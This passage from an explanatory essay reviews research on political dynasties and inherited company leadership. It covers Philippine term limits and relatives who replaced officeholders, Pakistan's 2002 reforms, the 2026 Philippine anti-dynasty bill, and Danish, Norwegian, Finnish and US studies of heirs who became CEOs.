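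Chairs also seem to have lost some of their power. In 2019–20, the chairs of Senate committees were about 40% more effective than the average senator by this measure, and subcommittee chairs only about 10%, according to Vanderbilt University (2021). Party leaders now set much of the committees' agenda, according to the Batten School at the University of Virginia. Fouirnaies found a similar shift in the states, where the value of a party leadership post to donors grew about five times as fast as that of a committee chair. He argues that this is not because parties started choosing better fundraisers as leaders, since the growth also appears in donations made just after an election, when few legislators are raising money. But his estimate for those donations is too imprecise to settle the question (0.04 points a year, standard error 0.03).

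These studies are decent evidence that chairs and party leaders influence decisions, but much weaker evidence that their positions help them win re-election, because none of the studies measured votes. More donations might win some votes, but many chairs hold safe seats and would win without the extra money. Fouirnaies found that when states allowed unlimited corporate donations, the share going to leaders and chairs rose by 13 percentage points. The legislators who gain most from loose rules could therefore protect themselves by keeping stricter rules from coming to a vote, though he doesn't show that they do.

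### Federal spending and House votes

There is a direct estimate of how public spending affects votes. Earlier studies had found almost no effect, possibly because members who expect a hard race try harder to secure money for their districts. Suppose that, without extra spending, a safe member would get 65% of the vote and a threatened member 50%. The threatened member then secures an extra $100 per resident for the district and gets 52%. The money added 2 points, but someone who simply compared the two districts would conclude that it lowered the member's vote by 13 points.

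Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes*, addressed this problem by using federal spending in the rest of the state as an instrumental variable for spending in a district. Governors, senators and mayors also influence where federal money goes, so spending tends to be high or low across a state. Spending elsewhere in the state therefore helps predict a district's spending, but it shouldn't depend much on the strength of that district's challenger.

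With this method, Levitt and Snyder estimated that an additional $100 per resident in spending is worth as much as 2% of the vote to the incumbent. In a district of 600,000 people, that would cost $60 million. Transfer payments such as pensions had no effect on votes, perhaps because voters know that their representative didn't arrange them.

The instrument is plausible but imperfect. A new military base in the next district may create jobs for people who commute there, and they may reward their own representative with their votes. The estimate would then wrongly attribute those votes to local spending.

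Even if the estimate is right, spending probably explains only a small part of the incumbency advantage. To gain 7 or 8 points from spending, an incumbent would have to obtain almost $400 more per resident than a newcomer could, and Berry and Fowler's results suggest that most members can't increase spending much even by joining a powerful committee. Incumbents could still gain if voters credit them, and not their challengers, for money that would have come anyway, but that advantage would come more from publicity than from control over the budget.

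### Jobs for politicians' relatives

Mayors in the Philippines have considerable power over hiring, and local businesses may also want to please them. In *Do Politicians' Relatives get Better Jobs?*, Fafchamps and Labonne (2016) used records on 20 million people in 709 municipalities, collected between the local elections of 2007 and 2010. They identified relatives by shared surnames, a method that works well in the Philippines.

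About 3.3% of the relatives of people elected in 2007 were managers, the best-paid occupation, compared with 2% of the population. But political families may have better jobs even without a relative in office, so Fafchamps and Labonne's best comparison is with the relatives of people who won in 2010 and hadn't run in 2007. Both groups belong to families that can win elections, but only the first had a relative in office when the records were made.

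| Relatives of officials elected in 2007 compared with | Additional chance of being a manager, in points |
|---|---|
| The whole population | 1.5 |
| The whole population, after controls such as age and education | 0.75 |
| Relatives of candidates who lost in 2007 | 0.55 |
| Relatives of people who won in 2010 and hadn't run in 2007 | 0.48 |

About two thirds of the original gap disappears in the last comparison, so selection explains most of it. The remaining 0.48 percentage points are a 19% increase in the chance of being a manager. The gain was 0.85 points for relatives of mayors and 0.43 for relatives of councilors, as we would expect if the gain depends on power over hiring.

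Close elections gave a larger estimate. Relatives of narrow winners were 2 percentage points more likely than relatives of narrow losers to have a professional or managerial job. Fafchamps and Labonne think this is partly because winners punish the families of rivals who nearly beat them. Relatives of candidates who narrowly lost in 2007 were less likely to be managers than relatives of candidates who narrowly lost in 2010, after the records were made, but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Narrow winners' relatives also had 0.68 more years of education than narrow losers' relatives, which makes this estimate less trustworthy than close-election estimates usually are.

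Officials seem to favor their educated relatives for these jobs. Educated relatives gained the most, and managers with a relative in office were slightly more likely to have a degree than other managers. Fafchamps and Labonne suggest that officials want managers they can trust. Such managers could also help at elections, because incumbents often expect local bureaucrats to support them. But Fafchamps and Labonne measured jobs, not votes, so their study can't show whether hiring relatives keeps a mayor in office or starts new political careers.

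### Families that hold several offices at once

In the setter model, the setter has to offer something the voters will accept. That limit disappears if the person who can reject the proposal is a relative of the setter. Dulay and Go (2021), in *When running for office runs in the family*, studied this arrangement in the Philippines, where several members of a family often hold office at the same time. They call such families horizontal dynasties, to distinguish them from families whose members hold office one after another.

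These families are common. At least 113 of 149 Philippine city mayors belonged to political dynasties in early 2025, according to PCIJ's *113 out of 149 Philippine cities also ruled by political dynasties* (2025), although this count isn't limited to families with several members in office. Former president Rodrigo Duterte ran for mayor of Davao that year with his son Sebastian, the sitting mayor, as his running mate.

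Dulay and Go compared municipalities after close mayoral elections between 1988 and 2016. Mayors from horizontal dynasties spent 4 to 5% more than other mayors, according to Go's summary in *Dynasties* (2021), apparently because they faced weaker opposition inside the local government. A vice mayor from another family can hold up the mayor's plans, whereas an ally can "fast track the projects", as one mayor told them. The extra spending did not detectably increase economic growth or reduce poverty. Some of it may have been lost to waste or corruption, but the benefits might also take longer to appear or show up in other measures.

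Close elections make the municipalities comparable, but mayors from horizontal dynasties may still be richer, more experienced or better connected in Manila than other mayors, and any of these differences could raise spending. The argument therefore relies heavily on the evidence that the effect works through relatives in other local posts. Dulay and Go measured what these mayors did with power, but not whether the extra spending won them votes.

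### What officeholders can keep

Committee chairs mostly lose their control over the agenda when they give up the post. LegBranch's article follows 147 House members who first became committee chairs between 1973 and 2012. Of these, 68 stayed in the House after giving up the chair, and their bills often did worse than before they became chairs. Some of this decline probably happened because their party lost its majority, which makes it harder to pass anything. But experience chairing one committee didn't increase what members gained from chairing a second, so they don't seem to have learned a lasting skill.

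Business donors also quickly cut their support for legislators who lose committee seats. When a party loses many seats in Congress, some of its remaining members have to leave their committees. Powell (2014), in *Money in Exile*, used these forced departures to show that business donors want immediate access. The published version reports that the industries a committee oversees cut their donations to the departing members and gave to the new members from the other party instead, while partisan donors gave the departing members more.

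Committee chairs can use campaign money they have already raised to buy standing in their party. Many chairs in safe seats pass funds to the party for closer races (Roll Call's *Gavels for top House committees don't always come cheap* (2023) describes the practice). Rodney Davis, a former Republican congressman, told Bloomberg Government's *GOP Chairs in Safe Seats Rake in Campaign Cash They Don't Need* that parties expect chairs to help vulnerable colleagues, because a party that loses its majority loses its chairmanships. The goodwill may outlast the chairmanship, but it doesn't guarantee re-election. Davis was the top Republican on a committee when he lost a primary after redistricting.

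A relative who has been a manager for three years keeps the savings and experience after leaving the job, and either could support a later campaign. The job itself is less secure. A lawyer at the Philippine Civil Service Commission, quoted by Fafchamps and Labonne, said that new mayors tell employees to "resign or I'll file a case against you".

A family that holds several offices is better protected because it can lose one and keep the others. If it loses control of the local government altogether, the same powers work against it. In Pasig, a city in Metro Manila, the Eusebio family lost the mayor's office to Vico Sotto, who won again in May 2025 (PCIJ, 2025). A political scientist told PCIJ (2025) that families in this position find it hard to return because their successors use the office to strengthen themselves.

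## What happens to dynasties when rules remove the officeholder

Term limits and disqualification rules take a politician out of a race but leave the family its name, money and contacts. If the advantage of office belongs only to the person who holds it, it should end when a rule removes that person. It mostly does in US state legislatures, where Fowler and Hall found that parties keep little or none of it when a term limit forces a member out. Political families in the Philippines and Pakistan have kept much more of their advantage after rules removed a member.

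### Term limits in the Philippines

The Philippine constitution of 1987, which followed the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos, limits House members, governors and mayors to three consecutive three-year terms. They can run for a different office immediately, or for the same one after sitting out a term. These offices had no term limits from independence in 1946 until Marcos declared martial law in 1972.

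Querubin (2013), in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, followed the House members and provincial governors who reached the term limit. The table shows what happened at the next election for those who won their third term between 1995 and 2004.

| At the next election | House members | Governors |
|---|---|---|
| Number who had reached the limit | 218 | 73 |
| A relative won the old office | 40% | 29% |
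| The politician won another top office (House, Senate or governor) | 15% | 40% |
| At least one of the two | 50% | 53% |

Querubin's data understate the share of families that stayed in power because they leave out politicians who became mayors or vice governors. Governors switched offices more easily than House members because most provinces contain several House districts, and a governor could choose the most promising one.

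In Camiguin province, Pedro Romualdo reached his term limit in the House in 1998 and became governor, while his son Jurdin won the House seat. When both reached their limits in 2007, they swapped offices.

These percentages don't measure the effect of the limits, because some of these politicians would have retired or lost anyway. Querubin therefore compared third-term incumbents, who couldn't run again after 1987, with second-term incumbents, who could. The two groups may also differ for other reasons, so he subtracted the gap between them in the years without limits:

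effect = (third-term − second-term, after 1987) − (third-term − second-term, 1946–1972)

The next table shows the estimated effect on the chance of staying in power, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. "Top office" again means the House, the Senate or a governorship.

| Who stays in power | House members | Governors |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent, in the same office | −56 (9) | −64 (19) |
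| The incumbent, in any top office | −47 (9) | −23 (20) |
| The incumbent or a relative, in the same office | −25 (9) | −36 (21) |
| The incumbent or a relative, in any top office | −15 (9) | −5 (20) |
| The incumbent or a relative, in any top office at any later time | +1 (6) | −5 (9) |

For House members, the estimated drop caused by term limits shrinks from 56 percentage points to 15 when Querubin also counts relatives and other offices. He concludes that the limits had no statistically significant effect on families' hold on power. But the confidence interval runs from about a 33-point drop to a 3-point rise, so the limits may well have kept some families out of office for a term. Because terms used to be longer, he also tried treating second-term incumbents before 1972 as equivalent to third-term incumbents after 1987, and found a clear drop of 34 points. He gives this version less weight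 because its comparison group includes first-term incumbents, who may differ in other ways.

The long-run result is more convincing. Its interval for House members, about −11 to +13, rules out a large lasting effect on families. The test is also demanding, because a second-term member counts as having stayed in power just by winning a third term.

### Challengers who wait for the limit

Term limits may even have made incumbents safer until they reached the limit. The share of second-term House members who won a third term rose from 52% in the period without limits to 77% after 1987. The average number of consecutive terms rose from 1.7 to 1.9, although nobody could serve more than three.

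A strong challenger has less reason to run against an incumbent who must leave in three years. Querubin's data on opponents fit this explanation. The share of candidates from political families rose from 18% to 26% in races for open House seats, but stayed at 15% among those running against incumbents. No House race was uncontested between 1946 and 1972, but 63 were after 1987, nearly all with an incumbent running.

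Other changes could also have helped incumbents, such as wider media coverage and new funds that House members could spend in their districts. But if challengers did wait, some politicians who would have lost earlier reached a third term. These weaker incumbents would have been more likely to lose the next election even without a limit, so Querubin's estimates probably exaggerate how much the limits did to remove politicians from office.

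### Women who replaced their relatives

Term limits on mayors had another effect on who held office. Women led 10% of Philippine municipalities after the 1995 elections and 16% after the 1998 elections, the first in which term limits forced mayors out. *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Empowerment* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubín, 2019) compared races in which the limit had forced the mayor out with other mayoral races from 1988 to 2010, accounting for lasting differences between municipalities and for national trends.

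Forcing the mayor out raised the chance that a woman won by 10.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1). In 1998, 41% of municipalities had such a race, so the limits can explain

0.41 × 10.5 = 4.3 points

of that year's 6.1-point increase in female mayors.

The entire gain went to women from political families, almost all of them relatives of the departing mayor. Other women were about 4 percentage points more likely to run when the limit opened a seat, but no more likely to win.

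Before 1998, a relative of the mayor ran in about 8% of races, and 15% of these relatives were women. When the limit forced the mayor out, a relative ran in about 54% of races, and 45% of the relatives were women. The chance that a female relative ran therefore rose from

0.08 × 0.15 = 1%

to

0.54 × 0.45 = 24%

Families needed successors more often, and when they did, they were more likely to choose women. Labonne and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shift toward women. One is that a term limit removes mayors at a younger age than retirement or death would, often before they have a son old enough to run. Jejomar Binay, the mayor of Makati, reached his limit in 1998, when his only son was 20 and the minimum age was 21. His wife Elenita won the office, served one term and made way for his return in 2001. The son became mayor in 2010, when his father reached the limit again.

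The researchers had no data on mayors' ages, so they tested this explanation with a simulation. They assumed that families prefer sons and that departing mayors are between 45 and 64. In the simulation, 54% of successors were men, close to the actual share. The explanation could therefore work, but other assumptions about age would give a different figure.

The other reason is that a husband who wants his job back may expect his wife to give it up more readily than a brother or son would. Filipinos call such temporary successors "benchwarmers". Among relatives who replaced a departing mayor, 31% of the women stepped aside after one term so that he could return, compared with 10% of the men. This evidence is more direct, though some wives may have stepped aside because they never wanted a political career.

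### A degree requirement and extra seats in Pakistan

Pakistan introduced two reforms at its 2002 elections, and their effects can be compared. General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a 1999 coup, wanted to weaken the political families that had held about a third of the National Assembly. He required candidates to have a bachelor's degree and increased the number of seats. Sonnet, working with Ali Cheema and Farooq Naseer, traced candidates' families to see what each reform did.

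The degree requirement disqualified at least 59 sitting members of the National Assembly. The researchers compared how results changed between 1997 and 2002 in districts that lost many members and in those that lost few. Where all the members lost their eligibility, the chance that a first-time candidate from a political family won a seat rose by 19 percentage points more (standard error 6) than where none did. The chance of winning seems to have fallen by about 13 points for first-time candidates from outside these families, though the evidence for that is weaker.

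The degree requirement didn't clearly change the total share of seats that political families won. The estimate, based on elections from 1988 to 2013, is an increase of 7 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to +20. The requirement could have reduced the families' share slightly, but a large reduction is unlikely. Families mostly replaced a disqualified member with a relative who had a degree.

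Officials allocated seats by dividing each district's population by the number of people per seat and rounding to the nearest whole number. In Punjab, for example, Attock was entitled to 2.56 National Assembly seats and got three, while Chakwal was entitled to 2.18 and got two. To study the extra seats, the researchers compared districts that gained a seat from rounding with districts of broadly similar size that lost one.

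This is less convincing than a comparison of near-ties, because it includes districts well above and below the half-seat cutoff, and the districts above it have more people. But political families had done about equally well in both groups in the four elections before the reform. In the three elections after it, an additional seat lowered the chance that a member of a political family won any given seat by 9.5 percentage points (standard error 3.3).

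The extra seats diluted the families' power without removing anyone from office. The families didn't win noticeably fewer seats in total, but their share fell. For example, if they win two of a district's three seats, they hold 67%, but if the district then gets a fourth seat and they still win two, they hold 50%.

Sonnet and his co-authors think the reforms had different effects because a family gains much more from its first member in parliament than from its second. Losing its only member threatens the family's access to power, so it finds a replacement. They describe a man who, after a court disqualified his brother in 2013, left his business overseas to run for parliament because the family felt it always needed someone in office. A family that already has a member in parliament has less need to win a new seat nearby, and only 23% of Pakistani political families ever ran two or more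 candidates in the same election.

Philippine families often hold several offices at once, usually different posts such as mayor and vice mayor, where holding one can make the other more useful. Pakistani families that ran several candidates also tended to spread them out, and 72% of them had candidates for both the national and a provincial assembly.

The researchers also suggest that new boundaries cut families off from the local organizers who deliver their votes. This probably explains less of the 9.5 points, because the reform redrew constituencies in both groups of districts.

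### What a successor can take over

A politician can't hand over years of experience, and many of the relatives who replaced Philippine House members had none of their own. They won anyway, so their predecessors' experience can't have been essential to holding the seat. The family's name, money and local supporters are more likely explanations, since a wife or son can use all of them at the next election. Some relatives were benchwarmers, who held the seat until the politician returned three years later, which suggests that a politician can lend this support to a relative and get it back.

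Relatives of sitting members probably benefit from more than a known surname. In House races between 1946 and 1972, they received about 11 percentage points more of the vote than candidates from other political families, according to Querubin, and the lead was larger after 1987. Those other candidates also had well-known surnames, but their relatives didn't hold the seat during the campaign. The gap fits the idea that control over public money and jobs helps a successor. But the sitting member's family may also have been richer or more popular than its rivals, and Querubin presents the figures only as a description.

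A relative's success in replacing a departing officeholder also doesn't prove that holding office perpetuates dynasties, because a landowning family that was powerful before any member held office could replace a departing member just as easily. Querubin's study of close elections is better evidence that office itself helps relatives. The evidence from term limits shows that much of the advantage, whatever its source, belongs to the family by the time the officeholder leaves.

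### The Philippine anti-dynasty law

The 1987 constitution also requires the state to "prohibit political dynasties as may be defined by law", but Congress never agreed on a definition. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed House Bill 8389, which still needed the Senate's approval (Magbanua, 2026, *Rep. Ortega calls House anti-dynasty bill ‘most realistic’ version*). Two academics called it a significant step (*Anti-dynasty bill close to realizing 1987 Charter’s intent*, 2026). Business and civic groups warned that it could strengthen dynasties instead (Virata, 2026, *Business groups reject anti-dynasty bill*).

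The House majority leader, Sandro Marcos, defended the bill as the version that could get enough votes, not the strongest one possible (Orcullo 2026, *Sandro*). He is a grandson of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos and a son of the current president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. His family has worked around term limits before. When Ferdinand Jr. reached his limit as governor of Ilocos Norte in 2007, he took over his sister Imee's House seat, and a cousin became governor.

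In September 2026 the Supreme Court ordered both chambers of Congress to pass an anti-dynasty law (Galvez, *SC directs Congress*, 2026). The president's office said it agreed, and the country's Catholic bishops called for a "genuine and effective" law (Interaksyon, *CBCP calls for anti-dynasty law*, 2026). Congress still appeared to be delaying in early October (Daily Tribune, *Delay favors political clans*, 2026), and there is no sign that it has passed the law since.

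The Senate has moved faster on a narrower measure. In September, it voted unanimously to bar officials' relatives, up to the fourth degree, from government contracts (Oliquino, 2026, *Senate OKs bill disqualifying public officials' relatives from joining, securing gov't contracts*). The bill would limit what a family can gain from office without restricting who can run.

The effect of an anti-dynasty law will depend on whether it covers relatives who serve one after another as well as those who serve at the same time. A ban only on serving at the same time would have stopped the Romualdos from holding Camiguin's House seat and governorship together, but would still have let Elenita Binay serve as mayor until her husband could return to the office.

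## Inherited leadership of family firms

A mayor's wife or son has to win an election to take over the office, but a family with most of the votes in a company can choose its chief executive (CEO). This is because shareholders elect the board, which appoints the CEO. When the owner dies, the heirs usually inherit the shares and, with them, the power to choose the next CEO.

Families can often control who runs a firm with far less than half of its shares. Pérez-González (2006), in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, reports that families had stakes in about 35% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and held 18% of the shares in these companies on average. The remaining shares usually belong to many investors who find it hard to act together. If a badly chosen CEO costs such a company $100 million, the family loses $18 million and the other shareholders lose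 $82 million. A parent who enjoys seeing a daughter run the company may think that is worth $18 million, but the other shareholders get nothing in return for their loss.

### Owning a firm and running it

A family can also keep its shares and hire a professional manager. Lemos and Scur (2018) report in *All in the Family* that studies of family ownership have found good effects, bad effects or none, while most studies of CEOs who inherited the job have found that they do worse than professionals.

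Lemos and Scur use the World Management Survey, which scores 18 management practices from 1 to 5 based on managers' answers to open questions. The practices include how a firm sets targets, monitors production and manages staff. Firms led by a descendant of the founder scored 0.29 standard deviations lower than companies owned by many small shareholders, while family-owned firms led by a professional scored only 0.10 lower. Management quality therefore seems to depend more on who runs the firm than on who owns it, although badly managed firms may find it harder to attract a professional.

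Families that control a firm usually keep the top job too. *Underperformance in Family Successions* (Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson, 2024) found that relatives took over in 67% of the successions it studied, all at Norwegian firms where the family kept at least a third of the shares. *Planning for Family Succession* (Domnisoru and Miller, 2025) found that in Finland, relatives replaced 56% of departing CEOs whose family owned at least half of the firm, and 16% of those whose family didn't.

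### Danish successions and the sex of the first child

Selection also complicates comparisons between heirs and professional managers. A parent may hand a healthy business to a son but hire an outsider to run a troubled one. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, found signs of this in 5,334 CEO changes at Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. The companies that chose a relative of the departing CEO were smaller and already more profitable.

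They measured profit by the operating return on assets, a firm's earnings before interest and tax divided by the book value of its assets. A firm with assets of 10 million kroner and earnings of 650,000 kroner has a return of 6.5%, the average in their data. For each firm, they compared the average return in the three years before the succession with that in the three years after, adjusting for changes in the rest of the industry. The return rose by 1.3 percentage points under unrelated successors and fell by 0.1 points under relatives, a gap of 1.4 points.

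Bennedsen and colleagues tested whether the relatives caused this gap by using the sex of the departing CEO's first child as an instrumental variable. More than 80% of these children were born before 1980, when few parents could learn a child's sex before birth, so their sex should have been random.

| Departing CEO's first child | Successions | CEO's own child took over | Another relative took over | Any relative took over |
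|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 2,216 | 12.7% | 16.7% | 29.4% |
| Boy | 2,476 | 23.5% | 15.5% | 39.0% |

Having a first-born son raised the chance that a CEO's successor would be a family member by almost 10 percentage points, and all of the increase came from children succeeding their parents.

The change in return around the succession was 1.2 points worse where the first child was a boy. Dividing this by the increase in the chance of a family succession gives the estimated effect of a family successor:

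−1.20 ÷ 0.0955 = −12.6 points

After controls for the firm's size, age and earlier profits, the calculation becomes

−0.83 ÷ 0.0936 = −8.9 points

with a 95% interval from about −16 to −1. Bennedsen and colleagues summarize their results cautiously as a fall of at least four points. A fall of four points would take away more than half of an average firm's return, and a fall of nine points would turn it into a loss. With an interval this wide, the evidence that these heirs hurt profits is much stronger than the evidence on how much.

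### Could a son affect profits in other ways?

The calculation works only if the sex of the first-born child affects profits solely through the choice of successor. Some of the evidence supports this assumption. Before the succession, firms were about equally large, old and profitable whether the departing CEO's first child was a boy or a girl, and their profits had changed by similar amounts in the preceding years. The two groups of CEOs also had the same average number of children (2.2) and the same share who were divorced (6.7%).

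Domnisoru and Miller are more doubtful, because they found that Finnish business families behave differently after a girl is born. Among people who were self-employed at 57, those with a first-born daughter had 2.6% more children than those with a first-born son. Sons also joined the business more often. In industries with mostly male workers, about 43% of family-firm CEOs' sons had worked in their father's firm before the succession, and their sisters were 24 percentage points less likely to have done so. A first-born son could therefore affect a firm long before his father retires.

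This concern seems most serious for very small firms. Finnish firms too small to have a board or CEO had slightly fewer employees if the owner's first child was a girl, but Domnisoru and Miller found no clear difference among larger family firms. In Denmark, the estimated fall in profits was at least as large in firms with above-average assets. It also isn't clear why preparing a son for the job would lower profits once he had it.

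Bennedsen and colleagues also used the departing CEO's death in the year of the change as an instrument, and estimated a loss of 3.7 points (standard error 1.4). This instrument is imperfect too, because a death can disrupt a firm in ways unrelated to the successor. But its weakness is different from the other instrument's, and both estimates have the same sign.

### Where the losses are largest

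The main Danish estimate applies only to families whose choice of successor depended on the child's sex. A family with an outstanding heir would probably have appointed that person anyway, so the heirs in this group may be weaker than most. Bennedsen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these marginal heirs and others, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Heirs in general had 1.0 fewer years of schooling than professional successors, while the marginal heirs had an estimated 2.0 fewer. The 9-point estimate may therefore overstate the loss from a typical family succession. The simple gap of 1.4 points probably understates it if families tend to appoint heirs when the firm's prospects are good.

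The next table shows the estimated effect of a family successor in different kinds of firms. Every row except the first includes only firms or industries above the median on the given characteristic.

| Firms included | Effect on return, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| All firms | −8.9 (3.8) |
| Industries where family succession is common | −5.1 (4.1) |
| Industries with many competing imports | −9.7 (5.3) |
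| Firms with more assets | −11.4 (4.8) |
| Fast-growing industries | −12.1 (6.1) |
| Industries with unstable output | −13.3 (6.4) |
| High-wage industries | −14.1 (6.7) |
| Industries with well-educated workers | −15.7 (6.6) |

The losses look largest where a skilled manager should matter most, which makes sense if heirs are less able. But the standard errors are large, so most of the differences between rows could be due to chance.

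Pérez-González, who also worked on the Danish study, had earlier found a smaller loss in the United States. He studied 335 CEO successions at publicly traded companies with a large shareholder or ties to the founder's family. In 122 of them, the new CEO was related to the old one, to the founder or to a large shareholder. Within three years, these companies' operating return had fallen by about 2 percentage points relative to the others, or 14% of its earlier level.

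He had no instrumental variable, so the American gap could partly reflect the prospects of the firms that chose relatives. To test whether the heirs' ability mattered, he looked at where they had gone to college. Firms run by the 54 heirs who hadn't attended a selective college accounted for most of the gap, with returns about 25% lower than at firms with unrelated CEOs. Firms whose heirs had attended a selective college did not clearly do worse. An unrelated CEO's college made no difference, presumably because unrelated CEOs had already proved themselves at work. If poor prospects alone explained the gap, it is hard to see why it would occur mostly at firms whose heirs had gone to less selective colleges.

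These results suggest that a well-qualified heir may do a firm little harm. Global Network for Advanced Management's *Examining Family Businesses*, which describes the Danish research for managers, goes further and reports no difference in performance between heirs and professionals with similar qualifications. The 2006 paper, however, mentions that relatives did significantly worse than unrelated successors even among new CEOs who had never run a company before.

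### Heirs who have worked elsewhere

Kustec and colleagues found that an heir's earlier jobs matter a great deal in Norway. They divided heirs into insiders, who already worked in the firm or sat on its board three years before taking over, and those who came from outside. About three quarters of the heirs were insiders, and more than 40% of the insider sons had never had a full-time job elsewhere.

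They compared the firms with others whose CEO would change several years later:

| New CEO | Change in operating return, in points |
|---|---|
| Relative from inside the firm | −0.4 |
| Relative from outside the firm | +2.1 |
| Unrelated successor | +1.3 |

Relatives who came from outside the firm did at least as well as professionals, so the insiders account for the whole gap between relatives and professionals. The same pattern held among sons alone and among first-born sons alone, so a larger pool of candidates can't fully explain why the outsiders did better.

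Kustec and colleagues think that heirs who have worked elsewhere bring new ideas, while those who grow up in the business copy their parents. Heirs with outside experience had worked for larger firms, and after they took over, more employees left and the firm grew faster. But the most talented children may get the best offers from other employers, and the heirs with outside experience took over less profitable firms, which had more room to improve. The pattern held in the small group of firms where the old CEO had died, when the family had less choice about the timing. This doesn't show whether outside work makes heirs better or only reveals which ones are good.

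Training at home may still help if it is done well. *CEOs Who've Been Mentored Achieve Better Financial Results* (Quarato, Sanchez-Bueno and colleagues, 2025) reports higher returns in family firms where the departing CEO had mentored the successor. But parents may put more effort into mentoring a promising child, so the higher returns may partly reflect the child's ability.

### How families prepare sons and daughters

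Families that own Finnish firms often favor a son long before the CEO retires. Sons succeeded about 36% of the departing CEOs of family-owned firms, and daughters about 9%. In male-dominated industries, a daughter was 26 percentage points less likely than her brother to take over. Domnisoru and Miller also compared families that had only daughters with families that had only sons, and the gap was still 17 points. Many families without a son apparently prefer to give the firm to someone other than a daughter.

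Daughters got more schooling than their brothers but less experience in the family firm, and they were less likely to own shares in it or sit on its board. Four years before the succession, they already earned 27% less than their brothers. Daughters were more likely to take over in industries where most workers were women, and when the departing CEO was their mother.

Passing over daughters makes a small pool of candidates even smaller. Domnisoru and Miller found no consistent evidence that daughters who took over did worse than professional CEOs, so some families are probably rejecting their best candidate.

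Domnisoru and Miller found little evidence that CEOs' children of either sex did worse than professionals. The poor results came from other relatives, such as spouses and siblings. But those relatives took over from CEOs who were 46 on average, compared with 62 or 63 when a child took over. A CEO who leaves at 46 may be ill, or the firm may be in trouble. When Domnisoru and Miller used the sex of the first child as an instrument, as the Danish study had, their estimates were too imprecise to confirm or contradict the Danish result. The estimates in a Swedish study they cite, by Laurent Bach, were also too imprecise.

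### Why heirs might manage differently

Lemos and Scur examined whether the way heirs run their firms explains the lower profits. They traced the families of departing CEOs at 810 manufacturing firms in 12 countries, mostly in Europe and Latin America. Among CEOs with the same number of children, those with at least one son were about 30 percentage points more likely to pass the firm to a relative. Using this difference as an instrument, they estimated that a family successor lowers a firm's management score by 0.8 standard deviations.

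They estimate the implied productivity loss at 5 to 10%. In their mostly European data, management that was one standard deviation better went with about 6% higher sales from the same workers and equipment. In Brazil, it went with about 13% more value added. A difference of 0.8 standard deviations therefore corresponds to roughly 5% and 10%. These are correlations, but an experiment with Indian family firms provides some evidence that better management raises productivity. Firms that adopted similar practices raised their productivity by 17% within a year.

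The instrument is somewhat weaker than the Danish one. Parents can't choose the sex of their first child, but they can keep having children until they get a son, and Domnisoru and Miller's results suggest that some business owners do. Comparing families of the same size reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one family may have stopped at two children because it had a son, while another would have stopped at two anyway.

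Heirs had less education than professional CEOs, but this explained only part of the difference in management. Lemos and Scur suggest that heirs also have less to gain from managing closely. If able employees work hard only when someone is watching, better monitoring is useful to a CEO who is willing to fire people who don't work. But employees of a family firm often expect a job for life, and a CEO who breaks that unwritten promise damages the family's reputation. An heir who won't fire anyone therefore has little reason to invest in better monitoring.

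If this is right, firms that carry the family's name should have weaker management and lose fewer employees, because the family's reputation is more at stake. Lemos and Scur found patterns consistent with this, but they are only correlations, and families that name firms after themselves may differ from other families in many ways.

### Founders, adopted heirs and patient owners

Family firms often do well under their founders. Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit, cited by Pérez-González, found that founding families raised a company's market value only while the founder was an executive or director. Companies led by descendants were worth less. Founders don't seem to succeed through better management practices, since their firms scored as low in the World Management Survey as those led by descendants. They may have had an unusually good product or talent for business.

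Most new firms fail within ten years, so the ones that last until a succession tend to have had an unusually able or lucky founder. An heir is therefore likely to do worse than the founder. The same is true of a professional successor, so this can't explain why heirs do worse than professionals.

In some Japanese business families, the CEO adopts a promising adult man as his principal heir, a custom that Domnisoru and Miller mention and that Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues studied in a 2013 article. Adoption lets the family choose from a much larger pool than its own children and still keep the firm in the family. It also gives a biological son a reason to work hard, since his father can replace him.

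Relatives can also be useful where good managers are scarce. Domnisoru and Miller describe a model of American companies by Barton Hamilton and colleagues in which a ban on hiring relatives would lower profits. One reason is that some companies would have to pass over a capable relative and settle for a mediocre outsider.

The strongest argument for heirs may be that employees trust them to stay and to keep their promises. Belot (2025), in *Family businesses and labor relations*, reviews studies of family firms and finds that they generally lay off fewer people and have fewer strikes, less absenteeism and more satisfied employees. They also pay less, especially at the top, so employees partly fund their own job security through lower wages.

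This security may encourage people to try new things. Amore, Bennedsen and colleagues (2025), in *Family CEOs May Encourage More Innovation Than Non-Family Leaders*, studied more than 6,000 Danish successions with the same first-child instrument. In the five years after a relative took over, firms obtained more patents, and those patents were cited more often, than if a professional had taken over. Fewer employees lost their jobs. Heirs with engineering degrees, and to a lesser extent business degrees, were responsible for the increase in patents.

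Lower profits and more patents could both be real, because new products cost money before they earn any, and three years is a short time to judge them. But the earlier Danish study found no sign that heirs invested more or that profits recovered later. Many small firms never apply for a patent, so a few inventive firms could also account for the increase in patents while the typical heir's firm earned less. If the sex of the first child affects firms in other ways, both Danish results are in doubt. Patience is a plausible advantage of family leadership, but the evidence that family leadership lowers profits is stronger.

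### Keeping the job while doing worse

Studies of political dynasties mostly measure whether relatives win office, and seldom how well they do the job. A politician's daughter who wins her mother's old seat may have been the best candidate. For family firms, company accounts give researchers a separate measure of performance, and they show that a position can stay in a family even when the heir does worse than an outsider would have done. A family's long hold on a position is therefore weak evidence that its members are good at it.

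This doesn't mean that political heirs govern badly. A politician's daughter can't inherit a majority of the votes, so she has to persuade voters who have no family pride at stake. The comparison with firms is closer when a few people control the choice, as when a party leader nominates candidates in a safe district or a prime minister appoints ministers. But a party leader who chooses badly can lose the next election, while a majority owner can keep an unsuccessful son in charge until the money runs out.

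Shares are also an unusually secure form of what Dal Bó and colleagues call political capital, because a 60% stake gives an heir as much control as it gave the founder, while contacts fade and voters forget names. In their model, inherited shares count toward *δ*, what a family passes on whether or not a member gets the top job, if the family owned them before any member ran the firm. They count toward *γ*, self-perpetuation, only if a CEO used the position to acquire them. The Danish study can't separate the two, because it compares firms under different successors rather than families that gain or miss the top job.

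### What competition does to weaker firms

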